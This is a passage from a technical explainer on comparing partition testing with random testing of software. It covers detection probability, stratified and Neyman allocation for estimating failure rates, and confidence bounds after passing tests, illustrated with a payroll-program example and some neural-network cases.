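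Chen and colleagues replied that partition testing is not always better than random testing, so a tester might want protection against doing worse. They also denied having called proportional allocation the best. They recommended it to testers who know nothing about where the failures are, and agreed that others may do better with a different allocation. For example, a tester who gives a third of the payroll tests to back-dated corrections needs some reason to expect failures there.

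In their reply, they also pointed out that if every subdomain gets at least one test, the detection probability cannot be lower than the highest failure rate of any subdomain, a guarantee that random testing lacks. This matters a great deal when the program fails on nearly every input in a small subdomain that random tests would seldom reach. It helps little with the payroll program, where the guaranteed detection probability is only 20%. Testing a subdomain too small to receive a test under exact proportional allocation also means departing from those proportions. A few such departures do little harm, but many would bring back the losses that proportional allocation was meant to prevent.

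Ntafos also ran simulations in which the two methods differed very little. Increasing the number of tests from 100 to 4,000 raised the detection probability of proportional allocation from 93% to 99.95%, which Ntafos considered a small gain for 3,900 extra tests. Chen and colleagues pointed out that both methods already had detection probabilities close to 100% in nearly all of these simulations, so neither could do much better than the other. They also wrote that in a safety-critical system the difference between 93% and 99.95% "may mean life and death".

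They were right about those simulations, but Ntafos was closer to right about the size of the gain, which is usually small even when neither method is nearly certain to find a failure. If failure rates are low, proportional allocation reduces the probability of missing every failure by a fraction of roughly nV/2, where V = Σ p_i(θ_i − θ)² measures how much failure rates differ between subdomains. For 100 payroll tests, the reduction is about 2%. V is large only when a subdomain with a fair share of the inputs fails much more often than the rest, and random testing would find such a subdomain quickly too.

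That makes the effort of partitioning hard to ignore. Chen and colleagues treated effort as secondary, arguing that an ineffective method is a poor choice however little effort it takes. But random testing is nearly as effective as partition testing here, so Duran and Ntafos's point about the effort of drawing up a partition still applies. Böhme and Paul later included this effort in their analysis in *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing*. A systematic method can find more failures per test than random testing but fewer per hour.

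### When the failure rates are uncertain

All the results so far compare the methods on a program with fixed failure rates, even if the tester doesn't know them. Gutjahr (1999), in *Partition testing vs. random testing*, treated the failure rates as random variables and averaged over the programs the tester might face. Partition testing looks considerably better under this model. If the subdomains' failure rates are independent and have the same expected value, partition testing is at least as likely as random testing to detect a failure, and the two tie when the rates are certain to be equal. At best, partition testing's detection probability can be k times as high with k subdomains.

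The reason is easiest to see with one test in each of k subdomains, whose failure rates are independent and have the same expected value μ. The probability that all these tests pass is (1 − μ)^k on average. For k random tests, it is (1 − θ)^k, where θ is the program's overall failure rate and varies from program to program around the same average μ. Because (1 − θ)^k curves upwards as θ varies, its average is at least its value at μ. On average, random testing is therefore at least as likely to miss a program's failures, whatever the weights of the subdomains.

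In the partition with one huge subdomain and nine tiny ones, suppose each subdomain independently has a 1% chance that all its inputs fail, and otherwise none do. Ten random tests nearly all fall in the huge subdomain, so they find a failure only if that subdomain is bad, which happens 1% of the time. Ten partition tests, one in each subdomain, find a failure with probability 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. The same partition tests were about ten times worse than random testing when the failures were known to lie in the huge subdomain.

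Gutjahr's result is consistent with Chen and Yu's because their guarantee holds for every individual program, while the advantage Gutjahr found for partition testing is an average that allows heavy losses on some programs. The advantage also depends on the tester expecting the same failure rate in every subdomain. That expectation is reasonable for someone with no information, and Gutjahr found that partition testing was also consistently better in a related model with dependent failure rates. But a tester who had split off nine tiny subdomains where failures were especially unlikely would lose the advantage.

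Nearly all of the tenfold gain comes from finding failures in subdomains that contain very few inputs. If users also rarely enter those inputs, repairing the failures will make almost no difference to them.

### Whether finding failures makes the program reliable

Frankl and colleagues argued that detection probability is the wrong measure for a developer who tests to improve a program. They proposed comparing methods by the failure rate that remains after the developer repairs whatever the tests exposed. With a single failure region, meaning a set of failing inputs that one repair removes, the expected remaining rate is q(1 − d)^T, as in their model described earlier, and the two measures rank the methods the same way.

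With several failure regions the two measures can disagree. If a run in use hits region j with probability q_j and a debug test hits it with probability d_j, the expected failure rate after T tests and the resulting repairs is

q_1(1 − d_1)^T + q_2(1 − d_2)^T + … + q_m(1 − d_m)^T.

Frankl and colleagues describe a "debugger's nightmare", in which testers keep finding and repairing failures in regions with tiny q_j, and the program hardly improves.

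Frankl and colleagues give an example, in symbols, with two subdomains that each contain one failure region. For illustration, suppose the first region causes one failure in 100,000 runs, but half of the inputs in its small subdomain fail. The second causes one failure in 100 runs and lies in a subdomain that accounts for nearly all use. A debug tester runs 50 tests in each subdomain, and an operational tester runs 100 tests drawn from the operational profile.

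| | Debug testing | Operational testing |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of finding a failure | above 0.999 | 0.63 |
| Expected failure rate after repair | 0.0061 | 0.0037 |

The debug tester is almost certain to find the first region, but removing it lowers the failure rate by only 0.00001. Only 50 of the debug tests have a chance of finding the region that matters, compared with nearly all 100 of the operational tests. Debug testing does much better by the usual measure, but it leaves a program that fails about 65% more often than operational testing does.

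Frankl and colleagues also constructed the opposite case. After 400 tests on a program with 20 subdomains, operational testing was more likely to have found a failure, by 0.69 to 0.64, but debug testing left the lower expected failure rate, 0.00226 against 0.00250. The debug tester was good at finding the one large region and very bad at finding the 19 small ones. Operational testing caught up on expected failure rate after about 1,318 tests. Frankl and colleagues admit that this case looks contrived and the difference is slight. They think detection probability is more likely to mislead a debug tester than an operational one.

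Proportional allocation avoids this problem if its weights come from the operational profile. The earlier proof applies to each failure region separately. The probability that T proportional tests all miss region j is at most (1 − q_j)^T, which is the probability that T operational tests all miss it. Multiplying by q_j and summing over the regions shows that the expected failure rate after repair is no higher than with operational testing. This assumes that each repair removes exactly one region and that tests within each subdomain also follow the profile. Weights based on the number of possible inputs do not guarantee this result.

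An expected failure rate is an average, and a developer may care more about the chance of meeting a target. Frankl and colleagues consider a program with one large failure region, hit once in 100 runs, and five small ones, each hit once in 1,000. Its failure rate is 0.015 and the target is 0.010, so the developer must remove either the large region or all five small ones. A debug tester runs one test in each of six subdomains, with a 50% chance of finding each small region and a 1% chance of finding the large one. Debug testing finds at least one failure 97% of the time, compared with 9% for six operational tests, and leaves a slightly lower expected failure rate. But it meets the target 4.1% of the time, compared with 5.8% for operational testing, because all six operational tests, rather than just one, can hit the large region.

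In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs*, Pizza and Strigini (1998) extended this analysis to programs that start with different faults, and found stronger arguments for operational testing than earlier studies had. They illustrated the problem with averages by comparing two hypothetical methods. The first leaves an average failure rate of 0.010 but exceeds a required limit of 0.025 in 4% of cases. The second leaves a higher average, 0.015, but exceeds the limit in less than 0.1% of cases, so it is better for a developer who has to stay within the limit.

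## When does partitioning make an estimated failure rate more precise?

Partitioning makes an estimated failure rate more precise when the program fails much more often in some subdomains than in others and the tester knows how often users reach each one. If the tester divides the tests among subdomains in proportion to use, the gain is tiny for any program that fails rarely in every subdomain. The tester can gain more by giving some subdomains more than their proportional share of tests, but choosing those subdomains well requires knowing the failure rates that the tests are meant to measure.

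### The stratified estimate

A random tester draws n inputs from the operational profile, counts the failures and divides by n. A partition tester counts the failures in each subdomain separately. If θ̂_i is the fraction of the n_i tests in subdomain D_i that fail, the tester combines these fractions using the weights:

θ̂ = p_1θ̂_1 + p_2θ̂_2 + … + p_kθ̂_k = Σ p_i θ̂_i.

Statisticians call the subdomains strata and this sum a stratified estimate. On average, the stratified estimate corrects the misleading 7% failure rate from the payroll program's 300 tests to the true 0.38%.

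An estimate is unbiased if its average over many repetitions of the whole test is the true value. The stratified estimate is unbiased if the tests within each subdomain follow the operational profile, so that θ̂_i averages to θ_i, and the weights are correct, so that the sum averages to Σ p_iθ_i, which is θ. If the tester fixes the number of tests in each subdomain in advance, with at least one in each, these numbers affect only the variance, which measures how widely the estimate would scatter between repetitions.

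Score each test 1 if it fails and 0 if it passes. A single score from D_i has variance θ_i(1 − θ_i), and averaging n_i independent scores divides this by n_i. Multiplying the average by p_i multiplies its variance by p_i². The subdomains are independent, so their variances add up:

Var(θ̂) = Σ p_i² θ_i(1 − θ_i)/n_i.

For random testing the variance is θ(1 − θ)/n. In practice the tester has to put estimated failure rates into these formulas. If no test fails, the estimated failure rate and its estimated variance are both zero, as if the program were certain never to fail, so the tester needs an upper confidence bound instead.

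### What proportional allocation saves

Under proportional allocation n_i = np_i, and the variance becomes Σ p_iθ_i(1 − θ_i)/n. Subtracting this from the variance of random testing leaves

(Σ p_iθ_i² − θ²)/n = Σ p_i(θ_i − θ)²/n.

This is V/n, where V is the measure of how much failure rates differ that also governed the gain in detection probability. V cannot be negative, so proportional allocation never makes the estimate less precise than random testing, just as it never lowers the chance of finding a failure. *Weighted Statistical Testing based on Active Learning and Formal Verification Techniques* (ben Nasr Omri, 2015) proves the result for stratified sampling in general and then applies it to software.

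In a random test, chance determines which subdomain the input falls in and whether that particular input fails. Proportional allocation removes only the variation due to the choice of subdomain. When failures are rare, nearly all the variation in the estimate comes from whether the particular inputs fail.

A short calculation puts a ceiling on the saving. Let θ_max be the highest failure rate of any subdomain. Then Σ p_iθ_i² is at most θ_max × Σ p_iθ_i, or θ_maxθ, so V is at most θ(θ_max − θ). Dividing by θ(1 − θ) shows that the fraction of the variance saved is at most

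(θ_max − θ)/(1 − θ),

which is never more than θ_max itself. If no subdomain fails more than once in 1,000 runs, proportional allocation cannot reduce the variance by more than 0.1%. The number of subdomains does not appear in the limit. Cutting the input domain into a million pieces helps only if some of the pieces isolate inputs that fail often.

For the payroll program, partitioning can reduce the variance by at most about 20%, and it actually reduces it by about 10%. This reduction is modest even though the program gets one in five back-dated corrections wrong. Larger reductions need subdomains that are close to homogeneous. If every subdomain were perfectly homogeneous, the variance would be zero.

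### Neyman's allocation

The statistician Jerzy Neyman worked out in 1934 how to divide a fixed number of samples so as to minimize the variance. Write σ_i for √(θ_i(1 − θ_i)), the standard deviation of a single score from D_i. One extra test in D_i lowers the variance by about p_i²σ_i²/n_i². If this figure were higher in one subdomain than in another, moving a test to the first would improve the estimate. At the best allocation it must therefore be the same everywhere, which means that n_i is proportional to p_iσ_i:

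n_i = n p_iσ_i / Σ p_jσ_j.

The variance is then (Σ p_iσ_i)²/n. Compared with proportional allocation, this reduces the variance by a further Σ p_i(σ_i − σ̄)²/n, where σ̄ = Σ p_iσ_i, so the two allocations give the same variance only when every subdomain has the same σ_i.

For a given weight, the formula gives more tests to subdomains with a larger σ_i, which are not always the ones that fail most often. σ_i is largest when half of the inputs fail, and it drops to zero when all of them do, because a single test then reveals the subdomain's failure rate. More tests there would find failures but would barely improve the estimate of the failure rate. When failure rates are low, σ_i is close to √θ_i, so a subdomain that fails 100 times as often as another should get about ten times as many tests relative to its weight.

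The next table compares the allocations for the payroll program. The last column gives the number of tests needed to estimate θ to within 0.001 with 95% confidence, using the normal approximation.

| Allocation | Ordinary, mid-month and correction tests per 1,000 | Variance × n | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | about 900, 90, 10 | 0.00379 | 14,500 |
| Proportional | 900, 90, 10 | 0.00339 | 13,000 |
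| Even split | 333, 333, 334 | 0.00272 | 10,400 |
| Neyman | 687, 216, 97 | 0.00171 | 6,600 |

Neyman's allocation needs fewer than half as many tests as random testing. Even the equal split does better than proportional allocation here, because it gives more tests to the two kinds of request that fail more often.

The equal split can make the estimate either more or less precise, though. The programs below have two subdomains, with weights 0.9 and 0.1. The first three have an overall failure rate of 0.09 and are the same three used earlier to show how much an allocation can change the chance of finding a failure. The entries are the variance multiplied by n.

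| Failure rates (common, rare) | Random | Even split | Proportional | Neyman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.0819 | 0.1458 | 0.0810 | 0.0729 |
| (0.09, 0.09) | 0.0819 | 0.1343 | 0.0819 | 0.0819 |
| (0, 0.9) | 0.0819 | 0.0018 | 0.0090 | 0.0009 |
| (0.0001, 0.001) | 0.000190 | 0.000182 | 0.000190 | 0.000148 |

In the third program, where 90% of the rare inputs fail and the common ones never do, proportional allocation cuts the variance by 89% and Neyman allocation cuts it by nearly 99%. Neyman's figure is idealized because it requires putting every test in the rare subdomain, which makes sense only if the tester already knows that the common subdomain never fails. If the common subdomain failed 1% of the time, a tester who used this allocation and assumed a rate of zero there would not detect the failures, and the estimate would be too low by 0.009.

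The fourth program is closer to software that somebody might release. Proportional allocation reduces the variance by about 0.04%, too little to show in the table, while Neyman's allocation reduces it by about 22% by giving the rare subdomain 26% of the tests instead of 10%. Reducing the standard error (the square root of the variance) to a tenth of θ takes about 526,000 tests with random testing. Proportional allocation takes about 200 fewer, and Neyman's about 117,000 fewer.

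That second saving would not shrink if failures were rarer, because it depends on how the failure rates compare with one another. When all the rates are low, Neyman's allocation needs roughly (Σ p_i√θ_i)²/θ times as many tests as random testing, and this ratio stays the same if every failure rate falls by a factor of 1,000. The limit on proportional allocation therefore does not apply to partitioning in general. Even so, cutting half a million tests by 22% still leaves about 390,000 to run.

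A developer may care more about the cost of failures than about their number. According to Chen and colleagues, Gutjahr showed in 1995 how to allocate tests so that an unbiased estimate of failure cost has the smallest variance. If every failure in D_i costs c_i, a failure scores c_i instead of 1, and n_i should be proportional to p_ic_iσ_i. Suppose a wrong back-dated correction costs the payroll firm ten times as much as any other mistake. Corrections should then get just over half of the tests, although they make up 1% of the requests.

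### Were the earlier verdicts against partitioning wrong?

Nair and colleagues disputed some of the early conclusions against partition testing and treated the question as one of stratified sampling and test allocation. They also proposed creating the partitions with experimental design, the branch of statistics that deals with which combinations of settings to try, and illustrated this on a real application.

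One of their tools, which Chen and colleagues describe, converts a partition test into an equivalent random test. Define

ρ = 1 − (1 − θ_1)^{n_1/n} × … × (1 − θ_k)^{n_k/n}.

A partition test with n tests then has the same chance of finding a failure as n random tests of a program whose failure rate is ρ. With one payroll request of each kind, ρ is about 7.5%, roughly twenty times the program's true failure rate θ of 0.38%. With 100 proportionally allocated tests, ρ is only 0.403%. The same partition can therefore greatly increase the chance of finding a failure or barely change it, depending on how the tester allocates the tests, and a general verdict on partition testing hides this difference.

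But ρ measures the power to find failures, not θ, the failure rate that users experience. Raising ρ does not by itself make an estimate of θ more precise. In the program where every failure is in the common subdomain, moving every test there would raise both the detection probability and the precision. If a rare subdomain failed on every input, moving every test there would make detection certain but give no information about the other 90% of use.

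In *Estimation of Failure Rate using Random and Partition Testing*, Hierons and Wiper (1997) derived conditions under which a functional partition gives a better estimate of the failure rate in use than random testing. A functional partition has subdomains based on what the program is supposed to do. Some such conditions are necessary because the even split raises the variance by 78% for the first program in the table and by 64% for the second, even with perfect weights.

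For estimation, then, the old verdict was partly right. If a program is fairly reliable and the tester allocates tests proportionally, the limit derived above means that partitioning adds almost no precision unless it isolates a group of inputs that fails often. But a tester who knows even roughly where failures concentrate can depart from proportional allocation and save a fifth or a half of the tests.

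Rough knowledge of the failure rates can also be wrong. Suppose the tester of the fourth program reverses the rates, expecting 0.001 in the common subdomain and 0.0001 in the rare one. Neyman's formula then gives the rare subdomain 3.4% of the tests, and the variance is about twice that of random testing. If every subdomain gets at least half of its proportional share, the variance cannot exceed twice that of proportional allocation, however bad the guesses are. A tester can ensure this by assigning half of the tests proportionally and the other half by judgement.

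### Learning the allocation while testing

Applying Neyman's formula exactly requires knowing the θ_i, and a tester who knew them would not need to estimate θ. *TS-Neyman* (2026) points out that testers learn the spread within each subdomain from the same samples they use for the estimate, so they have to make a sequence of allocation decisions. The paper is about evaluating machine-learning models, where a "test" may mean paying someone to label an example, but the same problem arises when testing a payroll program.

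The failure rates in the formula can be estimated from a pilot test, which works if the pilot finds many failures. But for the earlier program with failure rates of 0.0001 and 0.001, a pilot of 1,000 tests in each subdomain has a 33% chance of finding no failures, and the formula then gives no answer. The pilot has a 57% chance of finding failures only in the rare subdomain. The estimated σ for the common subdomain is then zero, so the formula assigns every further test to the rare one. The estimate settles near 0.0001, about half of the true 0.00019, and further testing under this rule will not correct it.

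A less extreme version of this error affects adaptive methods more widely. A subdomain that shows too few failures early on gets few further tests, so its estimate stays low. One that shows too many gets more tests, which bring its estimate closer to the true rate. On average the pooled estimate is therefore too low, which is the dangerous direction for a failure rate. A tester can avoid this by using the pilot only to choose the allocation and computing the estimate from later tests alone, as long as every subdomain gets some later tests. *Stratified Sampling for Quasi-Probability Decompositions* (2026), from quantum computing, notes that pilot data can be included in the final estimate rather than being wasted. To do this without bias, the tester has to fix beforehand how much the pilot's estimate will count. The paper concentrates on proportional allocation because that needs only the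 weights, which are known exactly in its setting.

Bayesian methods avoid estimates of zero. ben Nasr Omri uses a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible before testing. After k failures in n_i tests, the estimated rate is (k + 1)/(n_i + 2). If 1,000 tests in the common subdomain produce no failures and 1,000 in the rare subdomain produce one, the estimates are about 0.001 and 0.002. Both are too high, but Neyman's formula depends only on their relative size. It assigns 14% of the remaining tests to the rare subdomain, which reduces the variance of the estimate from those tests by about 12% compared with random testing. This is roughly half of the possible reduction, and the common subdomain still receives tests.

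Rekab, Thompson and Wu (2013), in *A Multistage Sequential Test Allocation for Software Reliability Estimation*, likewise use a Bayesian estimate of overall reliability. They fix the total number of tests but divide them among the partitions in stages, to minimize the expected loss from errors in the estimate. Adaptive testing, a related approach, selects tests during the assessment to reduce the estimate's variance. Implementations had simplified its decision rule to save computation, so they no longer followed the design that guaranteed a locally optimal choice. Lv, Yin and Cai (2014), in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Adaptive Testing Strategy for Software Reliability Assessment*, proposed a version based on gradient descent, a method that improves a solution by repeated small steps. They show analytically that this version remains locally optimal and converges to the globally optimal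 solution as testing proceeds, and their simulations and experiments support this.

The convergence guarantee applies to long tests, and a short test of a reliable program produces few failures to learn from. The program in the pilot example fails about twice in its first 10,000 proportional tests. No method can work out a good allocation from two failures without other information, such as the record of an earlier version.

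ben Nasr Omri's full procedure shows another way to lose the saving. It adds a cost of 1 − p_i to each test from D_i, to keep the tests closer to the pattern of use. With the true payroll failure rates, this gives corrections 39 tests in 1,000 instead of Neyman's 97, and the saving over random testing falls from 55% to 41%. The procedure then adds tests to the other subdomains until the whole set matches the operational profile. For 39 corrections to be 1% of the total, the tester has to run 3,900 tests. The final allocation is proportional, so the saving per test is back to about 10%.

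The procedure also lets developers repair faults between rounds while assuming that the failure rates stay the same. Ben Nasr Omri makes this assumption because, he says, nobody has a good measure of how much one repair changes the failure rate. If the repairs work, the earlier failures make the estimate too pessimistic, and if a repair introduces a new fault, the earlier passes make the estimate too optimistic. He leaves the case of new faults to future work.

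Testers of neural networks also use these methods, so how to group a network's inputs is now a practical question. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a replication study on language models for code, compares several strategies, including Neyman allocation and a gradient-based adaptive method.

### What a wrong weight does

Every saving so far assumes correct weights. If the tester uses weights w_i where the true ones are p_i, the estimate averages Σ w_iθ_i, and its bias is

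Σ (w_i − p_i)θ_i = Σ (w_i − p_i)(θ_i − θ).

The two forms are equal because both sets of weights add up to one. The second form shows that wrong weights add no error to the estimate when all the subdomains have the same failure rate, and add the most error when the rates differ widely. But widely differing rates are also the reason to use a stratified estimate.

Suppose the payroll tester believes that corrections make up 0.5% of requests instead of 1%, and ordinary monthly pay 90.5% instead of 90%. The estimate then averages 0.0028 instead of 0.0038, which is 26% too low. More tests make each θ̂_i more precise but don't correct the weights. After a million tests allocated by Neyman's formula, the tester would report a failure rate of 0.0028 with a 95% margin of less than 0.0001 either way, and the true rate would be far outside that range.

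A random sample of live requests needs no weights, because the requests already arrive in the proportions found in actual use. In this example, random testing with about 3,800 live requests has a standard error as large as the stratified estimate's bias. With more requests, it has a lower mean squared error than the stratified estimate with these weights, however many tests the partition tester runs. Random testing loses this advantage if the tester generates the inputs from the same mistaken profile, because the mistake then affects which inputs are tested.

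The tester can estimate the weights from a log of past use by counting how many of M logged requests fall in each subdomain. If the log is a random sample of the use that matters, estimating the weights adds about V/M to the variance of the estimated failure rate, compared with the V/n saved by proportional allocation. A log no longer than the test cancels the saving, while a log 100 times as long leaves 99% of it. Long logs are often practical because sorting a request into a subdomain takes much less work than deciding whether the program answered it correctly. But a longer log does not help if it comes from the wrong users. If the second payroll firm used the first firm's log, however long, it would estimate a failure rate of 0.0038 and then experience a rate of 0.0236.

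Even with perfect weights, an estimate can be wrong if the inputs tested within a subdomain are not representative of those that occur in use. Partition testers often draw these inputs uniformly. Suppose back-dated corrections drawn uniformly from all possible dates and amounts fail 40% of the time, while the corrections that clerks actually enter fail 20% of the time. The estimate then rises from 0.0038 to 0.0058, and more uniform tests would not correct the error. Splitting corrections into recent and old ones would reduce the error if the difference in failure rates comes mostly from the dates, but the tester would then need to know how often clerks enter each kind.

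## What failure rate can be claimed when every test passes?

If n tests drawn from the operational profile all pass, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the program's failure rate is below about 3/n. Partitioning leaves this bound unchanged if tests are allocated proportionally and raises it otherwise. Separate guarantees for every subdomain need far more tests than one guarantee for the whole program.

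### The bound for random tests

To find the bound, the tester asks how high θ could be without making n passes surprising. A program with failure rate θ passes n independent tests with probability (1 − θ)^n. Choose a small probability α, such as 5%, and solve for the failure rate at which all n tests would pass with exactly that probability:

(1 − θ)^n = α, so θ = 1 − α^(1/n).

A program whose failure rate θ is above 1 − α^(1/n) had less than an α chance of passing all n tests, so 1 − α^(1/n) is an upper confidence bound on θ, with confidence 1 − α. For large n, this bound is very close to ln(1/α)/n, where ln(1/α) is about 3.0 for 95% confidence and 4.6 for 99%.

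To support a claim of less than one failure in 1,000 runs at 99% confidence, a system must pass 4,603 tests without a failure. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a nuclear reactor whose software-based protection system had this target. The system had to handle 5,000 tests without a failure, each a simulated set of sensor readings that called for a shutdown.

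If many testers computed 99% confidence bounds in this way, at least 99% of the bounds would lie above the true failure rates, but this does not mean that a particular program has a 99% probability of meeting its target.

The formula includes neither the length of the program nor the number of possible inputs, which Hamlet considered a flaw. He thought that bigger programs should need more tests and that the required number of tests was much too low. For example, 45 passes are enough for 90% confidence that a program fails less than 5% of the time. His objection holds if the question is whether the program is correct. But a failure rate is a proportion, and the number of samples needed to estimate a proportion hardly depends on the size of the population, as with opinion polls.

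For most purposes, the number of passing tests needed is discouragingly high. Hamlet and Taylor calculated that claiming a failure rate below one in a million with 99% confidence takes about 4.6 million passes. They compared this with a more usual release test, which divides the inputs into 100 subdomains based on the specification and runs one test in each. If each of these tests is about as good as a random one, 100 passes show only that the program fails less than about once in 25 runs. The formula gives one in 22 at 99% confidence. Choosing better subdomains cannot make up for running 46,000 times fewer tests.

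Even a failure rate of one in 25 is optimistic, because it assumes that users reach the 100 subdomains equally often. If one subdomain accounted for 90% of use, the program could fail on most requests and still have a fair chance of passing the single test in that subdomain.

### The bound for partition tests

With n_i tests in each subdomain D_i, every test passes with probability (1 − θ_1)^{n_1} × … × (1 − θ_k)^{n_k}. The tester can rule out any combination of failure rates for which this is less than α. Since 1 − x is never more than e^(−x), all the combinations that remain satisfy

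n_1θ_1 + n_2θ_2 + … + n_kθ_k ≤ ln(1/α).

The left-hand side is the average number of failures that such a test would produce. At 95% confidence, then, the tests would have produced no more than about three failures on average. How much failure in use could that conceal? Each unit of n_iθ_i adds p_i/n_i to the overall failure rate, so the worst case puts all the failures in the subdomain with the most use per test:

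θ ≤ ln(1/α) × (the largest p_i/n_i).

Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) obtained this bound in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* for protection systems that face several kinds of emergency, and pointed out that it also applies to subdomains of a program's inputs. The approximation makes the bound slightly too high, but the error is small if the worst subdomain has had many tests.

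The weights p_i add up to one and the test counts n_i add up to n, so at least one ratio p_i/n_i must be 1/n or more. The largest ratio equals 1/n only under proportional allocation, where every n_i = np_i. The bound is then ln(1/α)/n, the same as for random testing.

Suppose the payroll firm repairs its program, which then passes 3,000 tests.

| Allocation | Ordinary, mid-month and correction tests | 95% bound on θ |
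|---|---|---|
| Random | about 2,700, 270, 30 | 0.0010 |
| Proportional | 2,700, 270, 30 | 0.0010 |
| Neyman, using the old failure rates | 2,061, 648, 291 | 0.0013 |
| Even split | 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 | 0.0027 |
| Mostly corrections | 300, 300, 2,400 | 0.0090 |

Neyman's allocation made the estimate more precise by using knowledge of which requests failed often, but here it raises the bound by about a third. The bound doesn't use that knowledge, so it must allow for all the remaining failures being in ordinary pay, which has received fewer tests than its share.

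Chen and colleagues nevertheless say that proportional allocation gives a sharper bound than random testing. They use ρ, the failure rate at which random testing would be as likely to find a failure as the partition test. After n passes, 1 − α^(1/n) is an exact upper bound on ρ. With proportional allocation, ρ is never below the true failure rate θ, so the bound also holds for θ, often with more confidence than stated. But the tester still cannot report a lower number, because the subdomains might all have the same failure rate, in which case ρ equals θ and there is no extra confidence.

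With other allocations, ρ can be well below θ. The tester who concentrated on corrections has a bound of 0.0010 on ρ, while θ could be as high as 0.0090.

### Failures that differ in cost

Partitioning can improve the bound if some failures cost more than others. In *On some reliability estimation problems in random and partition testing*, Tsoukalas, Duran and Ntafos (1993) added the cost of errors to a reliability model from the 1978 book by Thayer and colleagues. They compared the upper confidence bounds that random and partition testing give for cost-weighted performance. According to Chen and colleagues, Tsoukalas and his co-authors showed that when no test fails, the best allocation gives each subdomain a number of tests proportional to its weight times its failure cost.

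The argument for the partition bound leads to the same rule. If a failure in D_i costs c_i, the average cost per run is Σ c_ip_iθ_i, and its bound is ln(1/α) times the largest c_ip_i/n_i. The bound is lowest when these ratios are all equal, so n_i should be proportional to c_ip_i. If all costs are equal, this is ordinary proportional allocation.

If a wrong back-dated correction costs ten times as much as any other payroll mistake, corrections should get about 9% of the tests instead of 1%. After 3,000 passes, the 95% bound on cost per request is then 0.0011, in units of an ordinary mistake. Proportional allocation would give 0.0100, because all the remaining failures might be in corrections, which would get only 30 tests. Random testing does no better than proportional allocation here, so using the partition to give corrections more tests lowers the bound by a factor of about nine.

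Gutjahr's rule for estimating the same cost needs failure rates, but this one needs only weights and costs, which a tester is more likely to know in advance.

### Separate assurance for every subdomain

Hamlet distinguished "probably correct" from the weaker claim "unlikely to fail in use", and looked for a theory of the former that needed no operational profile. He borrowed it from Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), which analyzed mathematically what a computer can learn in a reasonable number of steps. Part of that theory gives the number of draws from a collection of several kinds of object after which any kinds still unseen are probably rare. Hamlet treated runs of a program as the objects, and failures as the kind that the tester has not seen.

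Hamlet and Taylor corrected the calculation and used it to compare partition testing with random testing on a program with 20 subdomains. They wanted the probability of a hidden failure anywhere to be below 0.001. A failure could be in any of the 20 subdomains, so each one has to meet a limit of about 0.00005. They reported that partition testing needed 89 times as many tests as random testing in the most demanding case, 38 times as many at 90% confidence, and 14 times as many at 50%. Partition testing needed fewer tests only at very low confidence, such as 1%.

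The published ratios of partition tests to random tests look about twice as high as they should be. Partition testing needs about 138,000 passes in each subdomain, or 2.8 million in all, to support a failure-rate limit of 0.00005 at 99.9% confidence. Random testing needs 62,400 under the published model, so the ratio is about 44, which is still a very large disadvantage for partition testing.

Testing the 20 subdomains separately takes 400 times as many tests as the ordinary bound, which needs only about 6,900 for the whole program. This is because the tester has 20 problems to solve and each needs 20 times as many tests as the original. Under Valiant's model, random testing also needs more tests, since the model counts success and failure in each subdomain as separate kinds of run, 40 in all. This lowers the ratio from 400 to 44. Hamlet and Taylor called the result "divide and founder",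 in contrast to "divide and conquer".

They had doubts about the model, although its approximations overstate the number of random tests and correcting them would only strengthen the result. They found it arbitrary to label each random test with the subdomain it came from, since the labels change the answer without changing the test. They also questioned whether a tester can draw runs independently from the space of all possible runs, when some execution patterns are very hard to trigger through the program's inputs. They concluded that the theory was "more questionable" than the conventional one, though its results were provocative.

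The calculation also confuses two quantities, treating 0.00005 first as the proportion of a subdomain's runs that fail and then as the probability that the subdomain contains any failure. Passed tests limit only the proportion, because a subdomain with one failing input among billions will pass almost any test. To show that the overall failure rate θ is below 0.001, it is enough to show that each subdomain's rate is below 0.001, because θ is their weighted average. Showing this separately for each of 20 subdomains takes 20 times as many tests as showing it once for the whole program, not 400 times.

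Hamlet had also described a situation that favors testing each subdomain separately. If failures are as likely in one subdomain as in another, and random tests may almost entirely miss some subdomains, then no random sample of the whole domain, however large, gives the assurance that tests within each subdomain can. This is a good reason to test rare subdomains if the aim is correctness, but it matters less for the failure rate in use, because users rarely reach those subdomains either.

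### Sixty-two thousand cells

Guaranteeing each subdomain separately gets harder as the number of subdomains grows, and a neural network's input space may have a great many. Even a network with just two input variables has 62,500 cells if the range of each variable is cut into 250 parts. Suppose inputs in use are equally likely to fall in any cell, and the network passes 100 random tests in each.

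Pooling the tests gives 6.25 million passes with proportional allocation, so the 95% upper bound on the network's failure rate is 3.0/6,250,000, or about 5 × 10⁻⁷.

An assessor might instead compute a bound on each cell's failure rate and add the bounds up, weighted by use. The usual way to make all 62,500 bounds hold at once with 95% confidence is to divide the 5% chance of error equally among them. Each cell's bound is then 1 − (0.05/62,500)^(1/100), or about 0.13, and so is the weighted sum. This is about 270,000 times the bound obtained by pooling the same tests.

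The sum is so high because it assumes the worst about every cell at once. If every cell failed 13% of the time, the probability of 6.25 million passes would have about 381,000 zeros after the decimal point. The pooled calculation rules out this combination, which is impossible to do when calculating for each cell separately.

Most of the loss comes from ignoring the tests in other cells, rather than from requiring all the bounds to hold at once. The ordinary 95% bound on the failure rate of one cell with 100 passes is already 0.03. The same bound holds for all the cells together if the assessor makes no claim unless every test passes. If any cell failed more than 3% of the time, the probability that its own 100 tests all pass would be below 5%, so the probability that every test in every cell passes would also be below 5%. The higher figure of 0.13 is for an assessor who also wants to make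 claims about cells whose tests all passed when tests in other cells have failed.

Separate bounds, however, hold for any pattern of use. A network that fails less than 3% of the time in every cell fails less than 3% of the time for every user, even one whose inputs all come from one cell. The pooled bound of 5 × 10⁻⁷ depends on the cells having equal weight.

If a single cell accounts for 1% of use and still gets only 100 tests, the bound rises to 0.01 × 3.0/100, or about 3 × 10⁻⁴. Ten thousand random tests from the profile would give the same bound, so more than 99.8% of the 6.25 million tests contribute nothing to it. Once the assessor knows which cell it is, only about 63,000 more passing tests in that cell, 1% of the total, are needed to bring the bound back to 5 × 10⁻⁷.

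### What the bounds assume

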